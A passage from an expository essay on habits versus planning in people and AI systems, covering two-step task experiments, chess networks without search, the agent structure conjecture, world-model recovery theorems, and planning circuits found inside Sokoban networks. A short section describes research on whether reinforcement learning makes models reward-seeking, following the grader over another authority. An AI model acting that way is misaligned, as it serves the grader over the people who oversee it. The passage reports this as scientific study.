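In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that tests for planning repeatedly instead of once. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In every round they chose between two symbols, here called A and B. Symbol A led to a blue screen 70% of the time and a pink screen 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. On either screen they chose between two more options, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying out money.

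Habit and planning lead to different choices after a round in which A leads to the pink screen and the player wins. A player acting on simple habit becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a win. A planner instead raises its estimate of the pink screen's value. A leads to that screen with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, so if the estimate goes up by 0.1, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to B.

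The players showed signs of both methods. Winning made 14 of the 17 more likely to repeat their first choice, and 10 of the 17 reacted differently after an unusual transition, as a planner would. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had expected to carry only the model-free signal.

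*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) then simulated agents that produce the planner's pattern without planning. It used a simpler task in which each symbol leads to its usual screen 80% of the time. At any point, one screen pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two sometimes swap. One agent uses the result of the last round as a cue, much as the habit robot could learn to turn away at a red lamp. Ordinary model-free learning leads it to choose A after a win on blue or a loss on pink, and B after a win on pink or a loss on blue.

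| Last round | Simple habit | Planner | Habit that uses the last result as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, loss | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, loss | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |

Between swaps, this fixed habit picks the better symbol 80% of the time and wins about 61% of rounds. In the simulations, the simple habit won 59.4% of rounds and the planner 64.9%. Another agent keeps a running estimate of which screen wins more often, and by fixed habit chooses A when that screen is blue and B when it is pink. It did about as well as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's even in an analysis that covered several earlier rounds. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a full model of each agent to the data, but this works only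 if the researcher has thought of the right alternative.

On the original task, planning won about as often as a simple habit (55.7% and 55.8% of rounds, respectively). *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning on that task. These results don't show that Daw's players were using clever habits. Akam and colleagues think there is strong evidence that people plan when researchers explain the task to them in advance. They worry more about animals that practise long enough to discover the shortcuts.

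A sophisticated habit, which links a winning screen to a fixed choice, fails if A starts leading mostly to the pink screen, because winning on blue is then a reason to choose B. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* added reversals of this kind to its version of the task to rule out such habits.

### Stored predictions of future states

The successor representation is a method halfway between a habit and a planner. For each starting state s, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state s′, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is this stored number and R(s′) is the reward in s′, then

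value of s = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′),

where the sum is over all the states s′. An agent can learn M by trial and error, with the same sort of correction that the habit robot uses for its two numbers.

Suppose a visit counts for 10% less with every minute the delivery robot takes to get there. The robot reaches the office in two minutes through the door, so it stores 0.9² = 0.81 for the office on that route. The long corridor reaches a storeroom in three minutes and the office in five, so the robot stores 0.9³ = 0.73 for the storeroom and 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for the office. If delivering to the office is worth 10 points, the door has a value of 8.1 and the corridor 5.9. When the recipient moves to the storeroom, the robot changes only R, moving the 10 points from the office to the storeroom. The door's value falls to zero and the corridor's rises to 7.3, so the robot takes the corridor on its next trip.

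Locking the door, by contrast, leaves the stored 0.81 unchanged, so the robot keeps going to the door until experience lowers the number. A planner could change one fact about the door and recompute everything that follows from it, but the robot's stored prediction already combines those consequences in one number. The predictions are also based on the robot's usual movements. If it has always turned left at a junction, it may have no useful prediction about a room on the right, even if it has seen the doorway. The stored numbers are therefore a limited world model, which the robot uses without searching through possible plans.

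People show some of the same unevenness. In a 2017 experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, participants adjusted better to changes in reward than to changes in which state followed which. In Daw's task, the links between symbols and screens stay fixed, so stored predictions of this kind could also produce the planner's pattern. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* applies a similar idea to that task by combining stored predictions with simple habits.

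### Chess without search

Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact universal plan for chess, since moving one piece by a square can completely change the right move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can still learn a good approximation. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a search-based chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 8,864 days of computing in total. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

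The program chooses a move by running the network once for each legal move, usually about thirty times, and playing the one with the highest score. It doesn't generate the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish was rated 2713 against programs when given the same time limit it had when labelling the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it wasn't working as a look-up table.

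In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks like this. Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, and nobody has tested these networks in the slow games needed to judge a claim of grandmaster strength.

The lack of a plan was most obvious when the network was winning. Several moves could get the top score because each led to a forced checkmate, and the network had no record of which one it had started to pursue. It could switch between winning lines and end up with a draw or even a loss. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when the five best options all had a winning chance above 99%. Changing the starting position caused a bigger problem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network falls towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles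 the pieces on the back row.

Later networks play chess better without search than earlier ones did, and many of them also learned from search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) considers a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero the strongest. That network won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100, using one evaluation per move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how a related Leela network was trained. A tree search chooses the moves in the training games, and the network learns to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. If the search spends 600 of 800 visits on one move, for example, the target for that move is 75%. Here "without search" means only that the program around the network does not search, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside one of these networks.

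Miłosz and colleagues trained the strongest network further by letting it play itself without search. This raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 94.9% and kept its playing strength at or slightly above the original level. Training on puzzles alone raised the puzzle score more but lowered the network's rating in games by about 260 points. In October 2026, *CHSM8* rated the three networks by Ruoss and colleagues between 2403 and 2584 in games against Stockfish, with the middle-sized one ahead of the largest.

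Search still makes a large difference. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a single network scored 1,658 when it played its first choice and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The best search-based engines remain well ahead on their own rating list. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Ginsberg was therefore too pessimistic about how much of chess a compact policy could cover, but right that such a policy can't easily use extra time to play better.

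These networks are good because something else did the planning earlier. Stockfish searched billions of positions, and training compressed the results into a policy that can respond without repeating the search. Schoppers's planner did this for his robots, and practice may do it for a rat whose lever-pressing becomes a habit. The resulting policy is fast but tied to the goal and circumstances that the earlier planning covered. The chess network would need new training labels to pursue a new goal, whereas a search program could start on it after a change to its scoring rule. Stockfish also had a line of expected moves behind each estimate, but the network received only the estimate. Finding out what one of the network's moves is supposed to lead to may require running a search engine on the position again, and the network may not go on to play the line the engine finds.

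## What has been proved about behaviour and inner structure

The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained choose moves without searching, but Stockfish searched billions of positions to label their training data. Someone who saw only the moves could correctly infer that a planner was involved in producing them, but wrongly conclude that it was inside the network. Any proof that goal-directed behaviour requires agent structure has to account for cases like this.

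### The agent structure conjecture

Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He didn't think a giant look-up table was enough to disprove this, because the only way to get a table that behaves like an agent may be to have an agent search for it. A program that prints every possible table isn't enough either, since something still has to pick out the right one. His fuller version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent structure to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention.

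One reader asked about the *Sphex* wasp, which does the same thing whenever it meets the same stimulus. In the well-known story, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow and goes inside to check. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during each check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, dozens of times in a row. Later observers found some wasps less rigid than this. The wasp provides for its young, but nothing about the routine suggests that it is predicting or planning. However, many variations on the routine arose among the wasp's ancestors, and natural selection preserved the ones that worked. Under Garrabrant's fuller version, that history could count as the search, with the ancestral surroundings as the world model.

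The reader worried that this makes the conjecture too easy. Hitting a specific outcome always takes some information about it. If any source of such information counts as a world model, and any process that provides it counts as a search, then the conjecture is true but not very informative. Garrabrant still wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution. He suspected evolution alone couldn't produce much more than wasp-like behaviour, unless it produced organisms that did some searching themselves. He mostly expected that no set of definitions would make the conjecture true, useful and faithful to the original question.

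The conjecture also becomes less useful for control if the structure can lie in the past, because an overseer can't read or edit the plans of a process that finished long ago.

In Wentworth's 2022 version of the conjecture, the structure has to be in the system itself, and the probability of finding it there should approach 1 as the system grows larger or more capable. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits everyday life, but not one in which the agent can see the whole state of the world. A disproof has to work in every plausible framework, much as Gödel's incompleteness theorem carries over between systems of arithmetic. A single odd counterexample would therefore more likely lead to a rewording of the conjecture than refute it.

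In 2024, Alex Altair sketched a more mathematical version:

1. Take a varied class of environments and a large class of policies that includes look-up tables, rules of thumb and planners.
2. Run every policy in every environment, and measure how far its overall performance falls short of the ideal.
3. Discard every policy that falls too far short, or that takes too many symbols to write down.
4. Give each remaining policy a score for agent structure, from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent.

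The hope is that every policy left at the end scores at least 1 − ε, and that ε shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and the performance threshold gets stricter. The environments have to be varied because simple rules can pass in a simple class of environments, as wall-following does in loop-free mazes. The limit on policy length excludes look-up tables, which are far too long, but it has to allow at least one real agent, or no policy will pass.

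Altair hasn't defined the classes, the performance measure or the score for agent structure precisely enough for this statement to be true or false, so it is not yet a theorem, or even a conjecture in the strict sense. He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure.

Altair's version of the filter limits the length of a policy but not its computing time. This favours planners, because a program that searches through every possible plan can be very short, even if it takes centuries to choose an action. A strict time limit would favour stored reactions instead. Trained networks usually face both limits, since they have a fixed number of weights and a fixed amount of computation for each pass, so a theorem about length alone might not apply to them.

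### Steering without planning

Alex Flint replied to Wentworth with several examples of things that steer distant outcomes but don't seem to plan. A computer can take over other machines by running a script. A nuclear bomb reliably destroys whatever is around it. A pathogen can make a whole human population cough. An animal species can spread from one place and change every environment it reaches.

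Adam Jermyn answered that the bomb succeeds by brute force, because almost nothing can withstand so much energy. A theorem could exclude it by requiring the system's actions to suit the starting situation, since a bomb does the same thing everywhere. The pathogen fails the robustness test because people develop immunity and invent vaccines, just as the script fails when someone patches the flaw. If the pathogen evolves to get round these defences, it is a case of natural selection, like the spreading species. Jermyn found this the most confusing of Flint's examples. DNA reflects the environment it evolved in, and selection favours some alternatives over others, but only according to their immediate success. He suspected that "world model" and "planning process" might not be the right concepts for natural selection.

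Eigil Rischel argued from probability. Hardly any of a computer's possible starting states include an undisclosed flaw and a script to exploit it, so a person probably wrote the script, and that person has a world model. Flint replied that hardly any arrangements of atoms include a person who wants to take over the internet either, and that the script is more likely to form by chance because it is far simpler than a person. The argument therefore depends on whether we start from random arrangements of atoms or from a world that already contains programmers. In the second case, a working exploit is good evidence of a programmer, but this is again evidence about the script's history, not about what is inside the computer.

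Thane Ruthenis thought that whether a system needs a world model depends mainly on how strong the opposition to its goal is. If almost nothing can disturb the target, simple reactions are enough. An ordinary thermostat only has to cope with the weather, but one that kept a room warm while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it would have to deal with attacks it had never met. It would need a world model to counteract those attacks in advance, and a general way of getting solutions out of the model, because it couldn't store an answer to every possible attack. Wentworth agreed that robustness belonged in the conjecture and said he had left it out by accident.

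This reply is persuasive, but it makes the conjecture a matter of degree. A system needs only enough structure to overcome the disturbances it faces, and many useful machines may need very little.

Flint also gave an example that supports the conjecture. A central computer sends out robots that follow fixed rules, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and sends out more like them the next day. It is hard to identify a world model or a planner in this system. If the computer also uses the robots' video recordings to train a network that predicts how well a new design will do, and then searches for designs with good predictions, the system improves much faster. It now has an obvious world model and planner, both introduced to save time. Flint suspected, though, that this was just the arrangement human engineers had settled on, and that natural processes might organise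 the same information differently.

His procedure for mixing modelling with planning shows how. Suppose the delivery robot's plan is a single number x, the probability that it will try the door on its next trip. The robot draws candidate models of the building, some with the door open and some with it locked, and weights each by how well it fits what the robot has seen. Compared with taking the long corridor, trying the door saves three minutes if it is open and wastes two if it is locked. When the models with a locked door carry 80% of the weight, trying the door saves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes on average and wastes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The robot therefore lowers x slightly, discards the models and draws new ones.

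After many rounds, x reaches zero and the robot takes the long corridor. Its memory never contains an overall belief that the door is probably locked. An overseer could read the robot's plan, but the robot has no map that the overseer could correct.

Flint argued that every agent with separate modelling and planning has a mixed counterpart like this. If he is right, good performance alone can't guarantee that the parts are separate. He said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must separate them. Much of the conjecture would then still hold for agents with limited computing power, but nobody has produced such a proof.

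Having a planner also does not guarantee goal-directed behaviour. Flint pointed out that he could run a completely general planning program on his own computer and connect it to sensors and motors, but it would be too slow to do anything interesting.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this policy as a model of the environment.

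Such a policy can be trivial. Suppose a regulator has to keep a room in a predictable state, and closing the shutters always leaves it dark. The best policy is to close the shutters whatever state the room is in. By the theorem's standard this policy counts as a model of the room, although nobody could use it to predict anything else about the room. Wentworth does not consider the theorem even a partial solution to his problem, because it concerns only behaviour.

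### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved the stronger result that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from the agent's policy alone. By their definition, the policy then contains a world model.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. It assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the full state, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

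A goal can be a sequence of states to reach or a choice between sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate d limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent reaches a goal 80% of the time and d is 0.1, this agent reaches it at least 72% of the time. The same d must hold for every goal up to depth n.

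Suppose the door in the robot's building now sticks, and each push opens it with probability P = 0.7. The observer doesn't know this number and gives the robot an either-or goal:

- Flash a green lamp, then push the door on ten separate visits, and have it open at most k times.
- Flash a red lamp, then push the door on ten separate visits, and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't change how often the door opens, and it can always get back for another try. Its only real decision is which lamp to flash. The observer repeats the question with different values of k.

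| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The estimate equals P exactly only because P × 10 is a whole number. The robot's first action reveals the answer, so the observer never has to see it touch the door. Repeatedly halving the range of eleven possible values of k finds the switch in about four questions.

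An imperfect robot may pick the less likely option, but only if that option is at least (1 − d) times as likely as the other. With d = 0.1, no row in the table allows a mistake. With d = 0.5, the robot could pick wrongly at k = 6 or k = 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8 and the estimate could be from 0.6 to 0.8.

Ten visits make a goal of depth 21: one subgoal for the lamp, and two for each visit, one to push the door and one for what happens next. More visits give a better estimate, because the share of pushes that succeed stays closer to P. In general, the error is at most

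√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

For P = 0.5, the limits are:

| Failure rate d | Depth 51 (25 visits) | Depth 501 (250 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one therefore reveals an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Such an agent (d = 0.9) would need a depth of 4,501 to bring the limit on the error down to 0.033. The observer can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result. The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, but the proof only needs the agent to be competent at a small set of these either-or goals.

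Rare events are an exception. Suppose one push in a thousand swings the door into somebody on the other side. At depth 501 and d = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0021, about twice the true probability, so an agent could treat the accident as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard. The recovered model may therefore be missing the events that matter most to an overseer concerned with safety.

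Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a world model. For agents that can pursue many long goals on request, this contradicts Brooks's hope that robots could do without one. Brooks's own robots had a few fixed jobs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a door opens with probability 0.2, for example, one opening is less likely than seven failures in a row (0.8⁷ = 0.21) but more likely than eight (0.8⁸ = 0.17). From those two choices, an observer can tell the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

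The experiment used ten agents trained at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For the most experienced agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. Going up to depth 600 didn't reduce it further. For the least experienced agents, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because longer goals can't reveal what an agent never learned.

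All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition that d must hold for every goal. The procedure still worked, because the agents did well on average. This matters in practice, since no real agent is likely to meet that condition.

Richens and colleagues gave every agent in their experiment an explicit world model, which the agent used to calculate its answers. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether agents produced by model-free training have one.

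### Agents with simpler goals

The result depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state while its policy puts no bounds on any transition probability. Such an agent needs only a ranking of its actions. Suppose a robot has to get through one of two doors on its next move. It should pick the door that is more likely to open, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so an observer can't recover either number from its choice.

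Many useful agents have a single long-term goal instead of a whole range of them. Researchers at Dovetail worked out how much such an agent's policy reveals. They considered agents that maximise a reward that depends on the state, and an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities. When this observer learns the optimal policy, they gain

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

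bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

With 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. If two actions swap their effects in some state, the optimal policy swaps them too. This symmetry means that no policy is optimal in more environments than any other. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the set of possible environments to about a 95-trillionth of its original size, which gives 20 × log₂5, or about 46, bits of information about the environment.

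That is very little information for a world model. An environment of this size has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 states × 5 actions × 20 next states), and 46 bits is about as much information as fourteen decimal digits. Writing down the policy as a table, with one of five actions for each state, takes exactly the same number of bits. An agent that stores only this table satisfies the theorem, so an observer who sees an agent succeed at one goal can't conclude that it has a separate world model, let alone a planner.

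### When the agent can't see everything

Real agents rarely see the full state of the world, and many choose partly at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extended the main theorem to cover both cases. For agents that choose at random, the theorem now requires a failure rate below one half. An agent allowed to fail more often could choose between the green and red lamps by tossing a coin, which gives the observer no information. Below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though the bounds are looser.

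For deterministic agents that see everything, Cifuentes also proved that choices between just two sequences, like the runs of successes and failures in the experiment, are enough. With these simpler goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

The proof for agents with limited sight is strange because it applies even to an agent that moves at random after its first choice. Suppose the delivery robot is blind and every room feels the same to it. It flashes a lamp and then wanders at random. Because it can reach every state and has no deadline, it will eventually have pushed the door ten times, and how often the door opens doesn't depend on how the robot got there. Wandering is therefore an optimal way to pursue either option. The robot's only intelligent act is choosing the right lamp at the start, which requires knowing how likely the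 door is to open.

An observer can recover that probability from a robot that doesn't know where it is, can't tell when it has succeeded, and never plans a route. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the robot were penalised for taking too long. The result also depends on goals being defined by what is actually happening in the world. If they were defined only by what the robot observes, a robot with no useful senses could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

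Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach to limited sight by assuming that the observer can reset the environment to put the agent through the same history repeatedly. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals has to encode a model that predicts its future observations. The resets don't need to be exact, because accepting a situation close to the intended one adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials. Resets are easy to arrange in a simulator, but much harder for an agent working in an office or on the internet.

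### Why a world model isn't a planner

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a programmer could give the robot at the sticking door a list that reads "red for k from 0 to 6, green from 7 to 10". The robot looks up k, flashes the right lamp, and then goes back and forth to the door. An observer can calculate from the list that the door opens about 70% of the time, because the programmer put that information there, but the robot never calculates or predicts anything.

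A list can cover one door and ten visits, but a general agent has to handle far more goals. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical agent could store an answer to each of them. A general agent has to compute its answers from something more compact. An obvious way is to store the transition probabilities and search for a good plan, so we have a fairly good reason to expect planners in very general agents.

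But it isn't a proof, because the computation could be a mixed procedure like Flint's, which never assembles a world model, or simple arithmetic, as it is for the blind robot, which only has to compare two probabilities before it starts to wander. A proof would need to combine the range of goals in the Richens theorem with limits on length and computing time like those in Altair's sketch, then show that only a search can meet them all. Nobody has done this. The original Richens theorem wouldn't meet Wentworth's conditions anyway, because it deals only with behaviour and assumes the agent sees everything.

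An observer can also underestimate an agent. If an agent has an accurate world model but plans badly, its choices won't reflect everything in the model. Examining its internal activity might reveal information that the questions about lamps missed. Researchers have examined several trained networks this way, and some of them had learned to plan.

The recovered model is still useful without a planner. An overseer could use it to predict what would happen if the robot pushed the door, even in an environment that people don't understand well. But to predict whether the robot will push the door, the overseer has to know its goal and how it chooses, or ask for its choice in that exact situation.

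### What varied training favours

These theorems establish what must be true of a successful agent. Another approach is to study which strategies training makes more common. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced the Trait Selection Decomposition framework, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several models and training set-ups. Variety in training may be one source of such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, meaning that a system reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that.

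Training in varied environments could favour strategies that work across environments. Suppose the delivery robot trains for 1,000 trips. If they all take place in one building, the habit of turning left out of the mail room can earn reward on every trip. If they are spread evenly over 100 buildings, a habit that suits only one building can earn reward on just ten trips, while a strategy such as reading the floor plan and working out a route can earn it on all 1,000. That strategy may be slow and rarely used at first, but training reinforces it in every building.

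The toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same effect. The less likely reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to prevail. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Planning can also work across environments, so the same pressure could produce learned planners. It doesn't have to, because a good general rule might get as much reward with less computation. Reward-seeking doesn't always appear either. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for it that teaches a model what its grader rewards and what another authority wants, then checks whether more reinforcement learning makes the model follow the grader instead of the other authority. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before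 and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

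## Planning found inside trained networks

Theorems about behaviour can't show whether a particular trained network plans, so researchers have looked inside some networks. They study activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its output. If a network plans, some of its activations should correspond to a plan, and changing them should change what it does.

### What counts as evidence

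Bush and colleagues' test for planning has three parts: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them. Each part needs its own kind of evidence.

To look for plans, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict something, such as whether a robot will turn left at the next junction. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer. If the answer with the highest score is usually right on new examples, the activations contain that information.

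A successful probe doesn't show that the network has a plan, or even that it uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the delivery robot follows a fixed rule, taking the short route before noon and the long route afterwards. A probe that reads the robot's clock could predict its whole trip, although the robot has no plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a language model that only ever counts up in twos. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos doesn't take planning. They also point out that probes can pick up information that a network never uses. A powerful probe might work out the route by itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes that see only the network's input.

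Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations while it runs. Ablation sets some activations to zero, patching replaces them with activations from a run on a different input, and steering adds a pattern that represents different information. For example, if adding the "turn right" pattern to a network that controls a robot makes the robot turn right, and adding random patterns of the same size doesn't, the network probably uses that pattern to choose its turns.

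For something inside a network to be a plan, it must influence what the network does, and the network must have formed it in advance and checked where it would lead. Influence alone isn't enough, because the habit robot's two stored numbers also determine where it goes. The check is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, and research on language models has mostly tested for influence and for forming the plan in advance.

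### Planning in Sokoban

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. Their design, called DRC, stores its memory in a grid that matches the board and updates it several times before each move. The networks learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and rivalled agents with built-in planners such as MuZero. They also did better with extra time. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a 4.7% gain in solved levels when a DRC network sees the first position ten times before it moves. Guez and colleagues argued from this behaviour that the networks were planning, but they hadn't identified a plan inside one.

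Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network for 250 million moves on eight-by-eight boards, each with four boxes and four targets. It then solved 97.3% of levels it hadn't seen. They guessed that its plans would consist of information about individual squares, and trained probes for two concepts. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never".

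The simplest of these probes reads only the 32 activations that one layer stores for a given square. Probes that read activations did far better than probes that read the board itself. For box pushes, probes that also read the activations for the eight neighbouring squares scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for each direction, where 1 is perfect. Probes that read the same patch of the board scored about 0.4.

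Bush and colleagues also checked whether the network stores a list of upcoming moves. Probes for the player's move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given the board itself. The plan is therefore more like a set of directions tied to places on the board than a list of moves in order.

As the network computes, the arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets, in several places at once. In some levels, a short route for a box appeared first, and a longer one replaced it because the short one was impossible. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, though Bush and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative. When they made the player stand still for the first five steps, giving the network 15 extra memory updates, the arrows became steadily better predictors of what the player went on to do.

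Extra time made the biggest difference in 200 levels where a short-sighted move can make the level unsolvable. Each has a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The network solved none of these levels when it had to move immediately, but solved the vast majority after standing still for a few steps.

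Bush and colleagues then changed the arrows. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

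| Layer changed | Player takes the long path | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns succeeded about 30% of the time in most cases, so just disturbing the network produces some detours. The probe's patterns worked far more often, except for boxes in the first layer, where the gap was smaller. Adding the arrow for pushing the first box out of the way let the network solve corridor levels that it otherwise failed unless it had extra time.

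During training, the network also began to benefit reliably from extra time only after these arrows had formed. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same kind of planning in a more standard network, but left open whether a typical agent can learn to plan in a typical environment.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how another DRC network produces the arrows. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels store paths. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. Anyone who knows what the channels mean can read the plan without a probe.

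When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

The network builds a path through four overlapping processes:

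1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player by starting short path segments next to them.
2. Other weights extend these segments a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, which removes its last few steps and lets another route grow.
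4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights that extend paths encode where a box ends up after each push, so they are part of a world model, although nobody gave the network one. The third process is also better evidence of evaluation than a few examples of changing routes, because it explains how predicting that a route will fail eliminates it. The network therefore meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained independently.

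The researchers also used what they had learned to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and longer paths tended to be unstable. When they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. This would be hard to explain if it had only memorised routes.

The planner's goal doesn't quite match the reward. Training subtracted a little reward for every move, which should favour short paths. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network favours short paths because they are completed first. If segments grew by one square per update from each end, for example, a path of six squares would join up after three updates and a path of ten squares after five, by which time the shorter path could have suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take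 the longer of two paths. An engineer who looked in these channels for a penalty per move wouldn't find one, even though the network usually behaves as if it had one.

Their results also reveal a weakness in probes. The earlier probes gave some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Directly changing the channels for the player's movement made the network take a different action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when using a probe's pattern. For box movements, the figures were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%.

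### Look-ahead in a chess network

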